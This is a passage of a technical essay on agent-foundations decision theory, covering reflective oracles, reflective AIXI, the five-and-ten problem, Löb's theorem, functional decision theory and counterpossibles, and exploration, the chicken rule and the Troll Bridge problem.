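The hardest case is a machine L that asks the oracle whether L outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

- If 1 − q is greater than 1/2, the oracle must answer 1. Then q = 1 and 1 − q = 0, which is a contradiction.
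- If 1 − q is less than 1/2, the oracle must answer 0. Then q = 0 and 1 − q = 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − q is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random, and q = 1/2 is consistent.

Every reflective oracle therefore gives each of the two possible answers to this question with probability 1/2. A deterministic oracle could not answer it consistently.

### Why such an oracle exists

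For L alone, we can see this on a graph. If the assumed value of q is below 1/2, L outputs 1 more than half the time, so the required value is 1. If the assumed value is above 1/2, the required value is 0. At exactly 1/2, any value from 0 to 1 is allowed. The graph of the required value against the assumed value is therefore a horizontal line at 1, a vertical drop at 1/2 and a horizontal line at 0. It crosses the diagonal, where the two values are equal, at 1/2. Without the freedom to randomise at the threshold, the vertical part would be missing and the graph would never meet the diagonal.

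The general proof does the same for all questions at once. A candidate consists of two infinite tables, one with the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each question, and one with the probability that each machine outputs 1. We then correct each table using the other:

- In the table of answers, the corrected entry is 1 if the machine's probability is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any entry is allowed.
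- In the table of machines, we follow each machine for one step. A machine that stops gets 0 or 1, according to its output. A machine that flips a coin gets the average of the entries for the two machines it could turn into. A machine that calls the oracle gets a similar average, weighted by the table of answers.

A reflective oracle is a candidate that is among its own corrections. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists. The theorem requires each candidate's set of allowed corrections to be convex, and the map from candidates to these sets to have a closed graph. Both conditions hold because the oracle may give any answer, including a random one, when a probability is exactly at the threshold.

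This proof doesn't show how to find the oracle, but Leike and colleagues gave a procedure. It lists all questions in order. At stage k, it looks for a table that answers the first k questions with multiples of 1/2ᵏ and is consistent with what the machines do in their first k steps. It then tries to extend the table to the next stage, and goes back if it can't. Each stage has finitely many possible tables (at most 9³ = 729 at stage 3), and the existence proof ensures that the search can always continue, so each answer eventually settles. Nobody can tell when an answer has settled, so this reflective oracle is limit computable, the Δ⁰₂ level in the hierarchy described earlier.

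A machine therefore can't use reflective oracles to decide in general whether programs halt. If it could, it could calculate the limit-computable oracle's answers instead of asking for them. A version of L could then calculate the oracle's answer about itself and always output the opposite, without any randomness, but the case of L shows that this is impossible.

### An AIXI that is on its own list

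Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, first used the oracle to build a predictor. Its hypotheses are oracle machines that read the bits so far and return the next one. Some never return anything, so the predictor replaces each machine with a version that always does. This version queries the oracle at the threshold 0.5, then flips a coin. On heads, it returns the oracle's answer. On tails, it moves the threshold to 0.75 if the answer was 1 or to 0.25 if it was 0, then queries and flips again, halving the size of the move each time. For a machine with a cutoff of 0.6, the answers are 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 and so on, so the probability of returning 1 is 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/32 + … = 0.6.

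The predictor then draws one of these machines at random and keeps it with a probability equal to the machine's probability of producing the bits so far. Otherwise it draws again, until it keeps a machine and outputs that machine's next bit. This is Bayesian prediction by sampling, and because the predictor is itself an oracle machine, it is among its own hypotheses. Fallenstein and colleagues state that its predictions converge to the correct probabilities in every environment that an oracle machine can compute. One such environment always outputs the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability, and there the predicted probability of each bit converges to 0.5.

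They defined a reflective AIXI along the same lines, and Leike and colleagues used this approach to solve the grain-of-truth problem. Their list contains every environment that an oracle machine can compute, with the oracle filling in any missing probability. They prove that the completed universal mixture over this list is also on the list, and that an oracle machine can compute an optimal policy for it. An environment that contains such an agent is therefore already on the list, so the list doesn't have to be extended and the loop doesn't start.

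The optimal policy needs only one question per decision when there are two actions. A machine outputs 1 with probability

(V(pull) − V(leave) + 1) / 2

and the agent asks whether this probability is greater than 1/2. For the original lever with one step left, it is (0.5 − 0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.45, so the agent leaves the lever alone. If the two values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle breaks the tie. Leike and Hutter needed a small tolerance to make AIXI limit computable. With a limit-computable oracle, the reflective agent needs none.

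In the game with the setter, the oracle has to break ties with particular probabilities. Suppose it made the first agent pull with probability 0.7. The setter would then get 0.7 from a dead lever and 0.3 from a live one, so the oracle would have to tell it to make the lever dead. A pull would then be worth nothing, so the oracle would have to tell the first agent to leave the lever. The only consistent solution is for the agent to pull with probability 0.5 and the setter to make the lever live with probability 0.6. Each agent is then indifferent between its options. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. *Reflective Oracles* proves that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium in one-shot games, and that the oracle supplies the randomness.

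### What several such agents learn

Leike and colleagues show that if every agent knows the game and the other agents' policies, they all have optimal policies that together form an exact Nash equilibrium. These policies are optimal even after histories that never occur.

Agents that have to learn the game can do much worse, even if they have a grain of truth. In matching pennies, two agents each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. Leike and colleagues give the first agent a dogmatic prior for "heads, heads, tails" repeated forever, and the second a dogmatic prior for "always heads". The first agent then wins two rounds in three and the second wins one in three. Either could win every round by changing its policy, but each expects a reward of 0 forever if it does.

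Thompson sampling, which repeatedly draws a hypothesis at random and acts on it for a while, explores enough to avoid this. If all agents use it, then in any computable game and for any ε > 0, the probability that a given agent's policy is within ε of the best response to the others approaches 1 over time. But Leike and colleagues add that these agents typically don't learn what would happen after histories they never see, and consider this unavoidable for agents that start out not knowing the game.

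The 2016 paper also claimed that reflective agents meet the conditions of a theorem by Kalai and Lehrer, which says that Bayesian agents with a grain of truth approach a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game whose payoffs they know. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, observe that the paper neither proved this nor constructed the necessary list of policies. They construct the list and a mixture policy in it that dominates all the others, and then prove the convergence. They also remove the 2016 paper's condition that every agent must know that the others are Bayesian, and extend the oracle from two symbols to any finite number.

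Their paper also explains why the result doesn't contradict earlier impossibility theorems. John Nachbar had proved that in many repeated games, no list of policies can meet four conditions at once. One condition is that for every random policy on the list, the list also contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the random policy gives at least some fixed probability. The reflective list violates this condition. It contains a policy that, at each step t, does the opposite of what the oracle reports about the t-th machine. Every deterministic policy on the list corresponds to some machine t, so at step t it takes an action to which the opposing policy gives probability 0.

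### Many oracles

There can be more than one reflective oracle. Suppose two agents each choose a left or a right lever and get a reward of 1 if they choose the same one. They could both go left, both go right, or both choose at random with probability 1/2, and each of these equilibria has its own reflective oracle. The choice of oracle therefore determines which convention the agents follow. It also determines the output probabilities assigned to machines that never halt. In the existence proof, the value assigned to such a machine only has to stay the same from one step to the next, so any value works.

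The theorems assume that all the agents use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for agents in general, but suggest that it may be more reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. They leave open whether reflective oracles are in any sense the unique solution to the grain-of-truth problem. Meulemans and colleagues have since solved that problem with a variant they call the reflective universal inductor. There is no agreed way to choose among the oracles. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor noted that the real world contains no reflective oracles, so real systems that predict one another will need to be uncertain about mathematical facts.

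### What the agent expects from an action it does not take

Reflective AIXI can predict agents as powerful as itself, but its environments still have the form ν(e||a). Leike and colleagues write that the actions are "only *contextual*" and not part of the distribution. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the environment an agent faces, which consists of the game and the other agents, doesn't depend on the agent's own policy. As with AIXI, a pull therefore has a definite expected reward even if the agent is certain never to pull.

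Suppose two copies of such an agent play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, and each knows that the other runs the same program. Let c be the probability that the other copy cooperates. The expected payoff is 0.6c for cooperating and c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.8c for defecting, which is always more. Both copies defect and get 0.2, although both would get 0.6 if they cooperated. Each agent's model contains an exact copy of it, but when the agent considers cooperating, it changes only its own action and leaves c the same. Newcomb's problem raises the same dispute about whether this is a mistake.

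In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein and colleagues describe this rule as causal decision theory. They start with a program W for the whole world, including the agent A, and assume that the agent also has a program W_A that takes an action as input. The only requirement linking the two is that W_A must agree with W when given the action A actually takes. If the agent leaves the lever alone, W_A must therefore return 0.6 for leaving it. W_A could return any number below 0.6 for pulling, even if the lever is live, and the agent would still leave the lever alone and find its prediction confirmed. The oracle makes it possible to evaluate W_A when the world contains other agents, but it doesn't determine which W_A is correct.

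The other difficulties of the input channel, such as the anvil problem, also remain. The list now contains programs that accurately predict the agent's own behaviour, which AIXI's list was not guaranteed to contain. But programs that ignore the action tape still have no effect on the agent's choice.

The oracle can instead be used with a joint model, which has no input for actions, as later researchers did when they built a joint mixture. If such a model gives pulling probability 0, the probability of reward 1 given a pull is 0/0. A machine that tries to calculate this ratio never produces an output, so the oracle has to supply a value. Wyeth and colleagues note that this value is arbitrary. Some reflective oracles would give the untaken pull a reward of 1 with certainty, and others would give it a reward of 0.

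## Agents that can prove what they will do (up to 2019)

If a joint model assigns an action probability 0, conditioning on that action produces 0/0, and a value has to be chosen for it. Some researchers avoided the division by replacing probabilities with proofs. An agent that knows its own source code and the world's can look for a proof of "if I pull, the reward is 1" and act on what it finds. But such an agent can also find a valid proof that the better action gives a reward of 0.

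### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. The world is a program U that outputs 10 if the agent's program A outputs 10, and 5 if A outputs 5. A has the source code of both programs, including its own, which is possible through a standard technique known as quining. Demski and Garrabrant present the problem in *Embedded Agency*, in a chapter that first appeared online in October 2018 as *Decision Theory*. They cite a 2013 version by Benja Fallenstein. Their agent works as follows:

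1. Spend a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if A outputs 5, U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, U outputs y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with x greater than y, output 5.
3. Otherwise, output 10.

If the search is long enough, this agent always takes the five. This is surprising, because U's code makes the ten worth more, and so there should be no proof with x greater than y.

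The first reason is the meaning of "if" in formal logic. "If X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is.

| Statement | If the agent takes the ten | If the agent takes the five |
|---|---|---|
| If A outputs 10, U outputs 10 | true | true |
| If A outputs 10, U outputs 0 | false | true |
| If A outputs 5, U outputs 5 | true | true |
| If A outputs 5, U outputs 0 | true | false |

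If agent A takes the five, "if A outputs 10, U outputs 0" and "if A outputs 10, U outputs 10" are both true, so we can't learn from either one what A would get by taking the ten.

### Löb's theorem and the spurious proof

The second reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. Even a reliable system therefore cannot prove this implication for every statement.

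The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then P is true".

1. Suppose L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, since it can check a proof step by step. From L and "L is provable", it can derive P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
2. We assumed that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Combined with step 1, this gives "if L is provable, then P is true".
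3. That sentence is L, so the system has just proved L.
4. Since L is provable, step 2 gives P.

For the five-and-ten problem, let P be "if A outputs 5, U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, U outputs 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. A long enough search will then find a proof with x greater than y, and the agent will output 5.
2. If the agent outputs 5, U outputs 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't output 10.
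3. Steps 1 and 2 use only the source code, so the formal system can carry them out itself. It can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

Löb's theorem rules out the case in which the agent takes the ten, P is false, and no proof of P exists. Without the theorem, that case seems as consistent as the one in which the agent takes the five, P is true, and the agent has proved P.

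Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and use "spurious counterfactuals" as the broader term. LessWrong's *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines these as low evaluations of an action that are provable only because they are self-fulfilling. Searching longer doesn't help the agent, because it makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

### Why AIXI cannot make this mistake

AIXI evaluates an action by writing it on the action tape and running programs on it, not by looking for a true "if" statement about the action. Here the right program prints the number it reads. When that program runs on 10, its tape does contain a 10, so the calculation involves no false assumption from which anything could follow.

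A dogmatic prior can still make AIXI take the five because it expects hell if it takes the ten. That belief would be false, and taking the ten once would refute it. The logical agent has no false beliefs. If it knows that a lever is live and runs the same kind of search, with leaving the lever in place of taking the five and pulling it in place of taking the ten, it will prove that it gets 0 if it pulls, and it will leave the lever alone. The proved statement is true, so no observation can contradict it.

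### Two repairs that don't hold

Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is somewhat rigged, because any proof with x greater than y makes the agent take the five, and it takes the ten only by default. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what the two actions pay, starting with the shortest, and then take the better one. In the simple case this agent takes the ten, because the proofs that each bill is worth its face value are very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer if the world becomes harder to predict. If we replace U with a complicated program that gives the same outputs, a genuine proof has to work through the complications, while a spurious proof can skip them because it needs only the fact that the agent won't take the action.

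The other common suggestion is that a real agent is never certain. It may know its code but not whether its hardware will run the code correctly. Demski and Garrabrant reply that an agent can be 95% sure it faces a five-and-ten problem and still reason badly about that case. If it has proved that taking the ten pays 0 in that case, and nothing in the remaining 5% pays more than 10, it expects at most 0.50 from the ten and at least 4.75 from the five.

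An agent can also get a bad answer when it is uncertain about its own action. Suppose an agent leaves alone a lever that it knows is live, and would pull it only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. If the damage lowers its payoff by 0.9, the agent expects 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 from pulling, against 0.6 from leaving the lever alone. That is accurate for damaged agents, but an undamaged agent would get 1 from pulling. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with an agent that, on the assumption that it takes its best action, would pay a significant sum to have itself reset. *Embedded Agency* therefore turns to agents that actually take each action from time to time. According to *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, probabilistic learners can have the same trouble as provers, because a bet that depends on an untaken action is called off and a bettor who is wrong loses nothing.

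### Looking for the best outcome first

Self-fulfilling proofs can also help agents cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes FairBot, a program that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate, so no opponent can exploit it by defecting. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate in a game between two FairBots. If P is provable, both programs find a proof and cooperate, so P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, and both cooperate.

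Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that avoids spurious proofs by searching in a different order. It is a version of Wei Dai's 2009 updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy without first conditioning on what it has observed. The agent ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it checks each of its options to see whether Peano arithmetic proves that if the agent chooses that option, the outcome follows. It takes the first option for which there is such a proof. Since no program can always tell whether a proof exists, the agent needs a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best choice, not a practical program.

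In the five-and-ten problem, the search starts with the outcome 10. If the agent found a proof of "if A outputs 5, U outputs 10", it would output 5, U would output 5, and Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. If we trust Peano arithmetic, no such proof exists. The statement "if A outputs 10, U outputs 10" is easy to prove, so the agent takes the ten. This agent acts only on a statement about the option it takes, so the statement's condition is true and the outcome follows. The earlier agent acted on a comparison that included a statement about the option it rejected.

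The same agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, it can't prove that either action leads to a payoff of 1, but it can prove that cooperating leads to 0.6, because two identical programs have the same output. Two copies of reflective AIXI would get 0.2 each. Nobody has to mark the agent's action or the copy in the model of the world, because finding them is part of the proof.

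But the method fails if we apply it to any other agent. Suppose the options High, Med and Low lead to outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, and we ask which is best for a program that always outputs Low. Peano arithmetic proves that this program doesn't output Med, so it also proves "if the program outputs Med, the outcome is 3". The search may therefore name Med as the best option. This falls short of what Soares and Fallenstein wanted, which was a procedure that could identify the best action for any agent in any environment, given a description of both. They ask how complex a program has to be before it makes sense to ask what would happen if it chose otherwise, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

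They also describe a game in which the agent does badly because it predicts too well. Two players each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A human who knows that the agent is an excellent predictor writes 9, and the agent predicts this and writes 1.

The agent also needs proofs of definite outcomes, which may not exist in a random world. An agent that used probabilities instead would again get 0/0 for the options it doesn't take.

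### What a theory of counterfactuals would have to supply

Soares and Fallenstein treat the various decision theories as different ways to construct a world in which a deterministic agent takes an action it doesn't actually take. In their view, maximising expected utility therefore doesn't define a best action until we specify how to construct these counterfactuals.

They show this with an agent that follows the causal rule and knows that someone will copy it and make it play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy. If it can rewrite itself before the copying, the causal rule recommends becoming a cooperator. The copy will then cooperate too, and the agent will get 0.6 instead of 0.2. If the chance comes after the copying, the rule recommends no change, because rewriting one program no longer causes a change in the other. The agent's preferences stay the same, and only its counterfactuals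 change.

If an agent can prove what it will do, supposing that it does something else leads to a logical contradiction. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic the imagined world violates, and how the violation affects other programs. If a program A had a different output, what would an exact copy of A do? What about a program that does the same as A 80% of the time, or another agent's rough model of A? They concede that these questions may not be meaningful. *Embedded Agency* uses the term "logical counterfactuals" for the problem of how to reason about what would happen if you took one action when you can prove you will take another. Most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't apply, because they describe possible worlds in which something else happens, and here there are none.

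Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the right answer to the five-and-ten problem seems obvious to us because we look at it from outside. We describe the world with a gap where the agent goes and then try different agents in the gap, which makes the world a function of the agent. An agent inside the world can't observe that function. Demski and Garrabrant think the puzzle remains even if there are no correct counterfactuals and each agent invents its own, because people do somehow choose the larger bill.

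A person who knows they will take the ten may also have absurd ideas about the alternative, for example that they would have to be blind to take the five. This does no harm because they still take the ten. The formal agent's absurd belief is about the ten, and it keeps the agent from taking it. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making does something here that we don't yet understand.

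### Varying the output of a function

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed one answer in *Functional Decision Theory*. They treat an agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function that other things in the world may also compute, such as a copy of the agent or a predictor's model of it. They compare such systems to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but both show 7336. When two systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on it. If both calculators happen to be pink, though, the colour of one doesn't depend on the colour of the other in any sense.

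The agent asks what would follow if its function had a different output:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]

The maximum is over the actions a. P stands for the agent's beliefs, x for its observations and V for utility. G is a graph of what depends on what, including what depends on the results of calculations. The FDT inside the do-operator is a variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of its own function. The agent can reason about this variable without knowing its value.

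In Newcomb's problem, the function's output determines both the agent's action and, with 99% reliability, the prediction. The agent therefore values the two choices as the evidential rule does and takes only the opaque box. In the toxoplasmosis problem, the parasite doesn't compute anything about the agent's choice, so the agent's beliefs about infection are the same whichever action it considers, and it pets the kitten, as under the causal rule. Yudkowsky and Soares argue this for an equivalent case, in which a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. The theory gets the higher payoff in both problems that Everitt and colleagues used against the older rules. An agent that follows it also cooperates with an exact copy of itself.

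Being sure of its own choice doesn't mislead such an agent. It may be almost certain that it takes only the opaque box and that the box is full. When it considers taking both, it imagines that its function had a different output, in which case the predictor would probably have left the box empty. In the five-and-ten problem, a graph with arrows from the function's output to the bill and from the bill to the money gives 10 for taking the ten, whatever the agent has proved about itself.

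This works because someone supplied the graph G. Yudkowsky and Soares would have liked an operator that takes any logical statement and returns the agent's beliefs on the supposition that the statement is true, but they don't know how to define one. They instead make G an input, just as causal decision theory takes a causal graph as an input. Pearl and others have shown how to infer causal graphs from observation and experiment. No comparable method exists for inferring dependence on mathematical facts, and Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

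### Supposing that a mathematical fact is false

If the function outputs "cooperate" for a certain input, it does so by logical necessity, so a world where it outputs "defect" is as impossible as one where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call conditionals with an impossible first half counterpossibles and have no generally accepted theory of them. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory.

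An agent could have used a different function, but asking "what if I had?" doesn't avoid the problem, because the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses. To keep the prediction in line with the action, the agent would have to imagine that everyone who predicts its actual function predicts as if that function behaved differently, which is the same impossible supposition.

They reply that the difficulty is technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The agent also doesn't need a general theory, only answers to narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change if the agent's function had a different output. People answer such questions fairly well when they notice that someone is predicting them.

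But the comparison with mathematicians covers only part of the problem. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so nobody has found a contradiction in assuming it is false. The agent in the five-and-ten problem can prove which bill it takes, so it can find a contradiction in assuming it takes the other.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the paper for a journal and published his objections in 2018. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he writes that "we have no good models for supposing impossible propositions".

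When mathematicians suppose something impossible, they accept whatever follows from it. To show that there is no largest prime, for example, they suppose that there is one and derive a contradiction. If functional decision theory used suppositions in this way, everything would follow from the impossible supposition that the function recommends taking both boxes, including that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. The spurious proof fails in the same way.

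Another objection is that supposing a different output may make an agent's beliefs incoherent. The agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the output is not different. It would then be certain of some statements and also certain that something they imply is false, which no ordinary probability function allows. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that James Joyce's representation theorem, which derives the maximisation of expected utility from axioms about preference and belief, carries over to their theory. Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that beliefs stay coherent under a supposition.

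He also asks what happens to the function's other outputs when we imagine changing one. Suppose the function pulls a live lever and leaves a dead one alone. If we imagine that it pulls the dead lever, does it still pull the live one? If we can't hold that output fixed, the agent may judge an action in one problem by the effects of a different action in another problem.

Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose a mathematical falsehood when it could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that takes both boxes, which is false but possible. He also rejects some of the theory's recommendations, such as refusing to pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin, but concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

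Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, developed Schwarz's alternative. The phrase "my decision algorithm" can mean the particular function that I actually use, or whichever function I use in the situation I imagine. On the second reading, my algorithm could have chosen differently, because I could have had another algorithm. That reading is enough for people, who rarely know what function they compute. An agent has to suppose something impossible only if it is certain which function it uses and stays certain while it imagines a different output. An AI system with access to its source code might be such an agent, and the agent in the five-and-ten problem is defined to be one.

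For these agents, Kocurek suggests treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean. We can keep the ordinary laws of probability in the language we use to describe the agent, even if "not" and "and" behave strangely in the agent's own language. This addresses the worry about coherence, but it doesn't determine how probable the agent should consider a particular counterpossible. Kocurek doubts that one ordering or graph would work in every case, and suggests that artificial agents could instead learn by trial which graphs earn them the most utility.

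## Rules that keep every action possible (2016–2021)

If an agent is sure that it will leave the lever alone, the expected reward of a pull under its joint model is 0/0. Researchers proposed several rules that prevent this by keeping the probability of every action above 0. The expected reward of a pull is then defined, but it can still measure something other than what the agent wants to know.

### Actions that happen only by accident

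Take universes A (lever live) and B (lever dead) again, each with probability 1/2, but suppose that the agent almost never pulls. In universe A it pulls with probability 0.000001. In universe B a fault sometimes jerks its arm, so it pulls with probability 0.001. Conditioning on a pull gives an expected reward of

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.001) ≈ 0.001

so the agent leaves the lever alone for 0.6. Almost every pull in its model is a twitch next to a dead lever, and the estimate of 0.001 is accurate for twitches. If we move the fault to universe A, the estimate becomes 0.999 and the agent pulls. The lever is live with probability 1/2 in both versions, and only the location of a rare fault has changed.

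*Functional Decision Theory* presents the best-known case of this, the cosmic ray problem. An agent can take $1 or $100. With a tiny probability, a cosmic ray switches its choice, and it must then pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose that, under the agent's model, it almost always takes the $1. Taking the $100 is then a sign of a cosmic ray and is worth 100 − 1,000 = −900, so an agent that conditions on its action takes the $1. Its experience matches this estimate, because it takes the $100 only when a ray has hit it, and then it loses $900.

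If the model instead predicted that the agent almost always takes the $100, taking the $1 would be worth −999 and the agent would take the $100. In both cases the agent's choice confirms the prediction, and conditioning gives an agent that habitually takes the $1 no reason to change.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the cosmic ray problem to show that an agent that conditions on its own action can still choose badly when it is slightly uncertain what it will do. The possibility of a ray removes the 0/0, but the agent's estimate for the action it doesn't expect to take then assumes that a ray caused it. Agents that follow causal or functional decision theory ignore the correlation between rays and taking the $100, so they take the $100.

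After an improbable action, the most likely explanation can also be something stranger than a cosmic ray. In a comment on Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs, such as sceptical hypotheses. Suppose an agent assigns a one-in-a-billion probability to its senses deceiving it, and would pull the lever half the time if they did. If it otherwise pulls the lever once in a trillion steps, then after a pull, deception is 500 times as likely as the ordinary explanation. The agent would then evaluate the lever mostly on the assumption that its senses deceive it.

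### Exploring on purpose

The ordinary cases can outweigh the odd ones if the agent takes each action more often. To do this, it ignores its calculations with probability ε and picks an action at random. In the lever example with the fault in universe B, ε = 0.01 raises the estimate for a pull from 0.001 to about 0.455, close to AIXI's 0.5. With ε = 0.0001, the estimate is only about 0.046, because twitches remain much more common than exploratory pulls in universe B. So ε has to be large compared with the probability of a fault, and the agent may not know that probability.

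Researchers combined exploration with logical inductors, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has worked out whether they are true. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. The agent's next action is the result of a computation, so the market can also price "the agent pulls" and the reward given a pull. The agent takes the action with the highest expected reward at these prices.

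The market cancels bets on actions the agent doesn't take, but exploration ensures that some bets on actions it would otherwise avoid still pay out. As long as exploratory pulls keep happening, programs that predict their results correctly make money from those that don't, and the price moves towards the average result of a pull.

If the lever is live and the agent knows it, exploring with ε = 0.01 makes it leave the lever about once in 200 steps, which lowers its reward by an average of 0.002 per step. This loss is small, but like AIQI, the agent will also try actions that ruin it. If a third option would destroy the agent, the agent has a 96% chance of choosing it within 1,000 steps.

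Exploration also measures only what happens when the agent acts at random. Suppose a car's control system changes lanes only by randomly jerking the wheel. It will learn that changing lanes causes crashes. It has no data on deliberate lane changes, in which it would check the traffic first.

Newcomb's problem shows a more persistent version of this. Suppose an agent faces the problem repeatedly, and the predictor can foresee its deliberate choices but not its random ones. If the agent usually takes only the opaque box, the box is full. When exploration makes it take both, it gets $1,001,000, so it learns that taking both pays $1,000 more and switches. From then on the opaque box is empty. The agent gets $1,000 when it takes both boxes and nothing when exploration makes it take only the opaque one, so it concludes that it was right to switch.

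If the predictor can foresee the random choices too, the agent gets $1,000,000 when it explores by taking one box and $1,000 when it explores by taking both, so it learns to take one box. Its deliberate reasoning is the same whether or not the predictor can foresee its random numbers, but it ends up with $1,000,000 if the predictor can and $1,000 otherwise.

### The chicken rule

Agents that search for proofs can use a less demanding rule, which Vladimir Nesov proposed for the updateless agents described earlier. Before the agent evaluates its options, it searches for a proof that it will not take a particular action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. The rule is known as "playing chicken with the universe".

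If the formal system is reliable, the agent never has to do this. If the system proved "the agent doesn't pull", the agent would pull, and the system would have proved something false. A reliable system therefore contains no such proof.

The chicken rule blocks the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, which MIRI uses to introduce the difficulty with counterfactuals about an agent's own actions. That proof needs the step that if the agent can prove "the five pays 5 and the ten pays 0", it takes the five. The step fails under the chicken rule because the agent might first find a proof that it won't take the ten, and take the ten for that reason. To exclude this case, the system would have to prove its own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this kind can.

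The action the agent rejects is therefore possible only under unusual interpretations of arithmetic. In the real world, the agent doesn't pull the lever, and there is no proof that it won't. But the axioms of arithmetic also allow interpretations called nonstandard models, and in some of these the statement "arithmetic is inconsistent" is true. In those models, a "proof" that the agent won't pull exists, so the rule makes it pull. When the agent reasons about pulling, it may be reasoning about cases in which its own logic has failed, as the agent in the cosmic ray problem reasons about cases in which its brain has failed.

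An agent that uses probabilities can follow the same rule by taking any action to which it assigns probability 0. The rule then closely resembles exploration:

| Rule | The agent takes an action if | How often the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken rule with proofs | it can prove that it won't | never, if its logic is consistent |
| Chicken rule with probabilities | it gives the action probability 0 | never, if it gives probability 0 only to what its consistent logic refutes |
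| Chicken rule with a threshold | it gives the action a probability below ε | whenever it becomes too sure of itself |
| Exploration | a random number tells it to | at a fixed rate |

The threshold version needs no outside source of randomness, because the agent's own predictions determine when it explores. It also produces data about every action, whereas the first two versions produce none.

### Troll Bridge

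Abram Demski's Troll Bridge problem, based on results by Sam Eisenstat, tests the chicken rule and exploration together. An agent must decide whether to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a bad reason, a troll under the bridge blows it up, and crossing is then worth −10.

For an agent with the probabilistic chicken rule, a bad reason means that it crosses only because it gave crossing probability 0. The agent's probabilities respect logic, so it is certain of whatever it can prove. It follows these steps:

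1. If crossing has probability 0, cross.
2. If staying has probability 0, stay.
3. Otherwise, take the action with the higher expected value, and stay if they are equal.

We would expect such an agent to cross, since its logic is almost certainly fine. But let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, the result is −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose S is provable. The agent is then certain of S, so as long as crossing has a positive probability, it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying.
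2. Suppose the agent crosses anyway. It can't have crossed because of the expected values, so it must have crossed because it gave crossing probability 0.
3. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the result is −10. So if S is provable, S is true.
4. The agent has proved this from its own code and the troll's rule. By Löb's theorem, S is therefore provable.

The agent is now certain that the bridge would blow up, and it stays. If it had crossed because of a favourable estimate, it would have got 10. S is still true, but only because the agent doesn't cross.

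The same proof would work if the explosion's penalty were only 0.000001, and the agent would still give up the 10. It would do this however small a probability it gives to being inconsistent. So the agent hasn't weighed a small risk of faulty logic against a large reward.

Breaking ties in favour of crossing doesn't help either, because we can make the troll blow up the bridge after a tie as well.

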